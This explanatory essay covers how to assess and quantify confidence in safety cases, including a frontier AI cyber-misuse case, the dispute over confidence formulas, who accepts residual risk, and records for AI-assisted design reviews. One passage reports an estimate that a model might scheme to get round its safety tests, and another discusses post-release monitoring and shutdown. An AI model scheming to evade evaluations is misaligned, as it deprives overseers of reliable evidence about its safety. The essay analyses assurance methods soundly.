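In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case for an AI model that criminals might use in cyberattacks. They worked from a published template in which the developer argues that the model is safe because it can't give attackers much help. Developers can test this for familiar kinds of attack, but not for kinds that nobody has invented yet. For those, the developer relies on monitoring after release, and claims that it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day for detection, five for updating the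 safety case and one for shutting the model down.

Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for supporting its claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part of the template, then supposed that one doubt remained: monitoring might take more than a day to notice an attack. To accept that doubt, the developer has to estimate how likely a new kind of attack is to go unnoticed for longer than a day, and how much harm it would do. But the template relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee these attacks, so nobody can make a convincing estimate.

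Barrett and colleagues expect this problem to recur wherever developers deal with unknown harms by watching for them. They note that Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment but doesn't seem to provide a method for one, and they suggest relying more on resilience. NASA does this by designing parts to survive cracks its inspections might miss. This approach is harder for an AI developer, who would have to choose a worst case for an attack nobody has described, whereas engineers know what a crack can do to a part.

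Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely the template's doubts were to be right. Because experts' guesses are hard to reproduce, they prompted 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o mini, and gave them a summary of the answers between rounds until the estimates roughly converged. The estimates for seven of the eight doubts fell between 62% and 73%, including 69% for the possibility that serious attacks stay undisclosed. The estimate for the eighth, that a model might scheme to get round the tests, was 19%.

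Ten repeated runs gave similar figures, and the method did well on a selected set of forecasting questions. But copies of one model share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### The dispute over numbers

Combining such estimates caused more trouble. The seven-day claim has seven components: evidence for each of the three stages, a supporting condition for each, and a condition for the argument as a whole. If all seven must hold and are independent, 95% confidence in the claim requires 99.3% confidence in each (0.95^(1/7)). Barrett and colleagues also tried lower illustrative figures, such as 60% for the evidence on detection. Multiplying these gave an overall confidence of about 20%. A more cautious formula, which adds up the doubts, gave zero confidence. A full safety case would have many more components.

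Graydon and Holloway (2016) had already raised a more basic objection in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They concluded that such techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system should enter service. Most of the 12 techniques they reviewed were supported by little more than an example with a plausible answer. They tried to reproduce the examples, then looked for variations that would produce an implausible answer, and found them for nine of the techniques. This doesn't show that the other three work, especially as Graydon and Holloway hadn't reproduced an example for two of them.

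Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, explain one way the calculations go wrong. Some techniques calculate belief in a conclusion as

P(conclusion) = P(conclusion | all premises true) × P(all premises true) + P(conclusion | some premise false) × P(some premise false)

Suppose an analyst guesses that the pump would probably be safe even if one premise were wrong, and enters 0.7 for P(conclusion | some premise false). Engineers then discover that the valve against gravity flow doesn't work. The first product is now zero, but the formula still gives a belief of 0.7 that the pump is safe. Nešić and colleagues avoid this by calculating only a lower limit on belief, which leaves out cases where a premise is false and is therefore zero in this example.

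Their method gave sensible answers on the cases that had defeated earlier techniques, but they had designed it with those cases in mind. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, as is a clean report on a repaired design.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either of the formulas that Barrett and colleagues used, except in particular circumstances. They now choose a formula according to how the smaller claims support the larger one. The choice makes an enormous difference, as their example of three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% shows:

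| How the three claims support the larger one | Confidence in the larger claim |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and they may be related in any way | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the risk | 85% |
| All address the same doubts and overlap completely | 90% |
| All address the same doubts by independent means | 99.7% |

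The 99.7% comes from multiplying the three doubts (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2). This is too optimistic if the claims share weaknesses, and the same is true of multiplying the miss rates of three checkers. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and offer the 90%, which is the confidence in the best single claim, as a cautious alternative.

They also reworked the seven-day claim. Its three stages happen in sequence, and each stage's confidence already assumes that the earlier ones succeeded, so multiplying the three confidences is correct. The result is about 22% before allowing for the condition on the argument as a whole. The low confidence therefore came from the illustrative inputs rather than from a faulty formula.

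The argument for using numbers is that a rough estimate of doubt is better than none. Every developer balances cost against confidence, but Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many do so informally or never state the balance. An approver can't challenge a doubt that nobody has written down. Words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" differently, and this contributed to the failure. But Bloomfield and Rushby also recall that managers of the Challenger space shuttle relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather.

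Graydon and Holloway's criticism applies much more to calculated confidence in a whole argument than to a checker's measured recall. Anyone with the trial records can confirm that the reviewer found 44 of 48 planted errors, but no record can confirm an 83% belief that the pump is safe. The maker should therefore report the trial in full and use calculated confidence only to look for weak points, such as a claim that sharply lowers the total. Approving the pump because the total exceeds some threshold would be a mistake. If the approver needs a particular number, such as a maximum failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making it part of the claim and supporting it with its own evidence.

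### Who may accept the risk

Somebody still has to decide whether the residual doubts are small enough, and that decision shouldn't be left to the people who wrote the case. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers set out to show that their system is safe, which can bias how they read the evidence, so outsiders should also search for defeaters. In one example they cite, an external review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. The person who accepts the risk also needs the power to delay the product or pay for more safety work, because otherwise they can only agree.

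Some industries give this authority to more senior people as the risk grows. Under US defence acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, but serious and high risks need approval from successively higher executives. For medical devices such as the pump, the international standard ISO 14971 requires the maker's top management to set a policy on acceptable risk. The maker compares the risk that remains after its safety measures with criteria it fixed beforehand. If the risk fails those criteria and cannot practicably be reduced further, the maker has to show that the medical benefits outweigh it. Regulators separately decide whether the pump may go on sale, which matters because the patients who bear the risk have no say in the maker's decision.

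A common test in Britain is whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Whoever is responsible for the risk must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose the maker expects the errors that the reviewer missed to cause 0.05 deaths over the pump's life, and a second engineer's reading would prevent half of those deaths. If the maker values preventing a death at £2 million, the reading is worth £50,000. The maker clearly has to pay for it if it costs £20,000, and probably has to even at £75,000, because that isn't grossly more than the benefit. At £5 million, the maker could refuse. Some risks are too high to accept, however much it would cost to reduce them.

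The value of the second reading depends heavily on the expected number of deaths. When the only evidence for the prior was ten earlier designs, the chance of a critical flaw after a clean report ranged from 1.4% to 27%, which could change that value almost twentyfold. Whoever accepts the risk should see the whole range, not only its midpoint.

Barrett and colleagues warn that the executives who decide whether an AI company releases a model may have limited technical knowledge. They recommend showing these executives the confidence in each part of a case, visually where possible. Bloomfield and Rushby would also have the assessor end with a "sentencing statement" explaining why they judge the system safe or unsafe, or why the case is too weak to decide. The statement would describe the doubts the assessor explored and what evidence could prove the case wrong. An assessor who can't name such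 evidence probably hasn't understood the case. Requiring them to name it also makes it harder for approval to become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", where a safety case merely rubber-stamps the argument.

### When a checker turns out to be faulty

The evidence behind an accepted doubt can change after approval. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a project whose engineers issued the safety case and then discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, and those tests supported claims in many parts of the case. Safety cases are usually trees, with evidence at the ends of the branches. The tree shows which claim each test supports, but not which tests used the same equipment.

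Hobbs and colleagues propose labelling each piece of evidence with the people who produced and approved it, the equipment they used and the relevant dates. A program can then find everything that depends on one person or instrument and recalculate the confidence in the top claim. They tried this on a sample safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. The program flagged a 29-page report because its approver had passed it within three hours. Three hours may well be long enough to read 29 pages, so the warning could have been a false alarm. But the program then found that she had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by about 68%.

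That figure is based on rough estimates, and Hobbs and colleagues use such figures only to compare confidence before and after a change. The exact percentage hardly matters for that comparison. Whether the drop is 68% or 50%, the maker should have somebody else check a sample of Jane Green's work.

A supplier can change an AI reviewer overnight, so each clean report should include the reviewer's version, threshold and instructions, the version of the design it read, and the date. Suppose the pump's maker learns that the supplier updated the reviewer's underlying model halfway through the project. With these details, the maker might find that only 11 reports came from the new model, and repeat those reviews. If the safety case records only that somebody reviewed each part of the design, the maker may have to repeat all 30. The maker could also use the details to find supposedly separate checks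 that ran on the same model. The maker should keep records of failed and repeated runs too.

### The statement for the pump's reviewer

A vague safety case might describe the review in one sentence: "The design was independently reviewed." The table compares that sentence with a full statement for the same review. The version numbers are invented, as are any details of the trial and safeguards that did not appear in earlier examples.

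| Part of the statement | Full statement | What the vague sentence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Class of flaws | Errors in what the documents say, such as wrong signs, wrong units and contradictions. Excludes omissions. | Readers may think the review also covered missing hazards. |
| Setting | The pump's design and safety argument, reviewed one step at a time. | The reviewer's record may come from another kind of document. |
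| Version | Reviewer 2.3 at the strict threshold with instruction set 7, reading design issue D. | The maker may have changed the reviewer or the design since the review. |
| Trial design | Engineers planted 48 such errors, fixed the scoring rules beforehand and didn't tell the reviewer how many there were. The reviewer had one attempt. | Perhaps nobody has ever tested the reviewer. |
| Recall | 44 of 48, or 0.92, with a 95% lower bound of 0.82. | The reviewer may miss one error in ten or nine in ten. |
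| Blind spots | The reviewer found only 4 of 12 planted omissions. | The approver can't tell where another check is most necessary. |
| Dependence | The reviewer and the bench tests both rely on the same requirements. Nobody has measured how often they miss the same errors, so the case doesn't multiply their miss rates. | "Independently" may mean only that the reviewer came from another company. |
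| Credit claimed | Replaces an engineer's second reading for errors of this class. Replaces no part of the hazard analysis. | The maker may have dropped other checks because of the review. |
| Barrier behind it | Bench tests at every rate a nurse can enter, and a separate circuit that stops the motor if it turns too fast. | A missed error may go straight to the patient. |
| Events that void it | A change to the reviewer, its threshold or its instructions; a change to the design; designers using the reviewer while they draft; or a dangerous error of this class coming to light after the review. | The review seems to remain valid forever. |

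The recall figure lets the approver estimate how many errors remain. Suppose the reviewer found 11 errors of this class in the real design, and the maker repaired them without adding new ones. A reviewer that finds 11 in 12 errors would have missed about one. If its recall is at the lower bound of 0.82, it would have missed about 2.4. The clean report after the repairs barely changes these estimates. The maker therefore has to accept that about one to three errors may remain. It thinks the risk from them is small because of the bench tests and the separate circuit.

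An approver who sees a score of 4 out of 12 knows to look closely at the hazard analysis, where the missing valve should have come up. If the maker withholds the score, as it may want to, the approver might spend that time rereading the motor code, which the reviewer and the bench tests have already covered fairly well.

The statement is void if designers use the reviewer while they draft. They will already have removed the errors it catches most easily, so its recall in the formal review will be lower than 0.92. Of the events that void the statement, this is the easiest to overlook, because neither the reviewer nor the pump has to change.

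The maker doesn't have to repeat the whole table for each of the 30 claims. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping detailed technical material outside the main argument and linking to it. The claims can all link to one record of the reviewer's trial, with each adding only the design version, the credit claimed and the barrier behind it. If a supplier's update later voids the trial, the maker can follow the links to every claim that relied on it.
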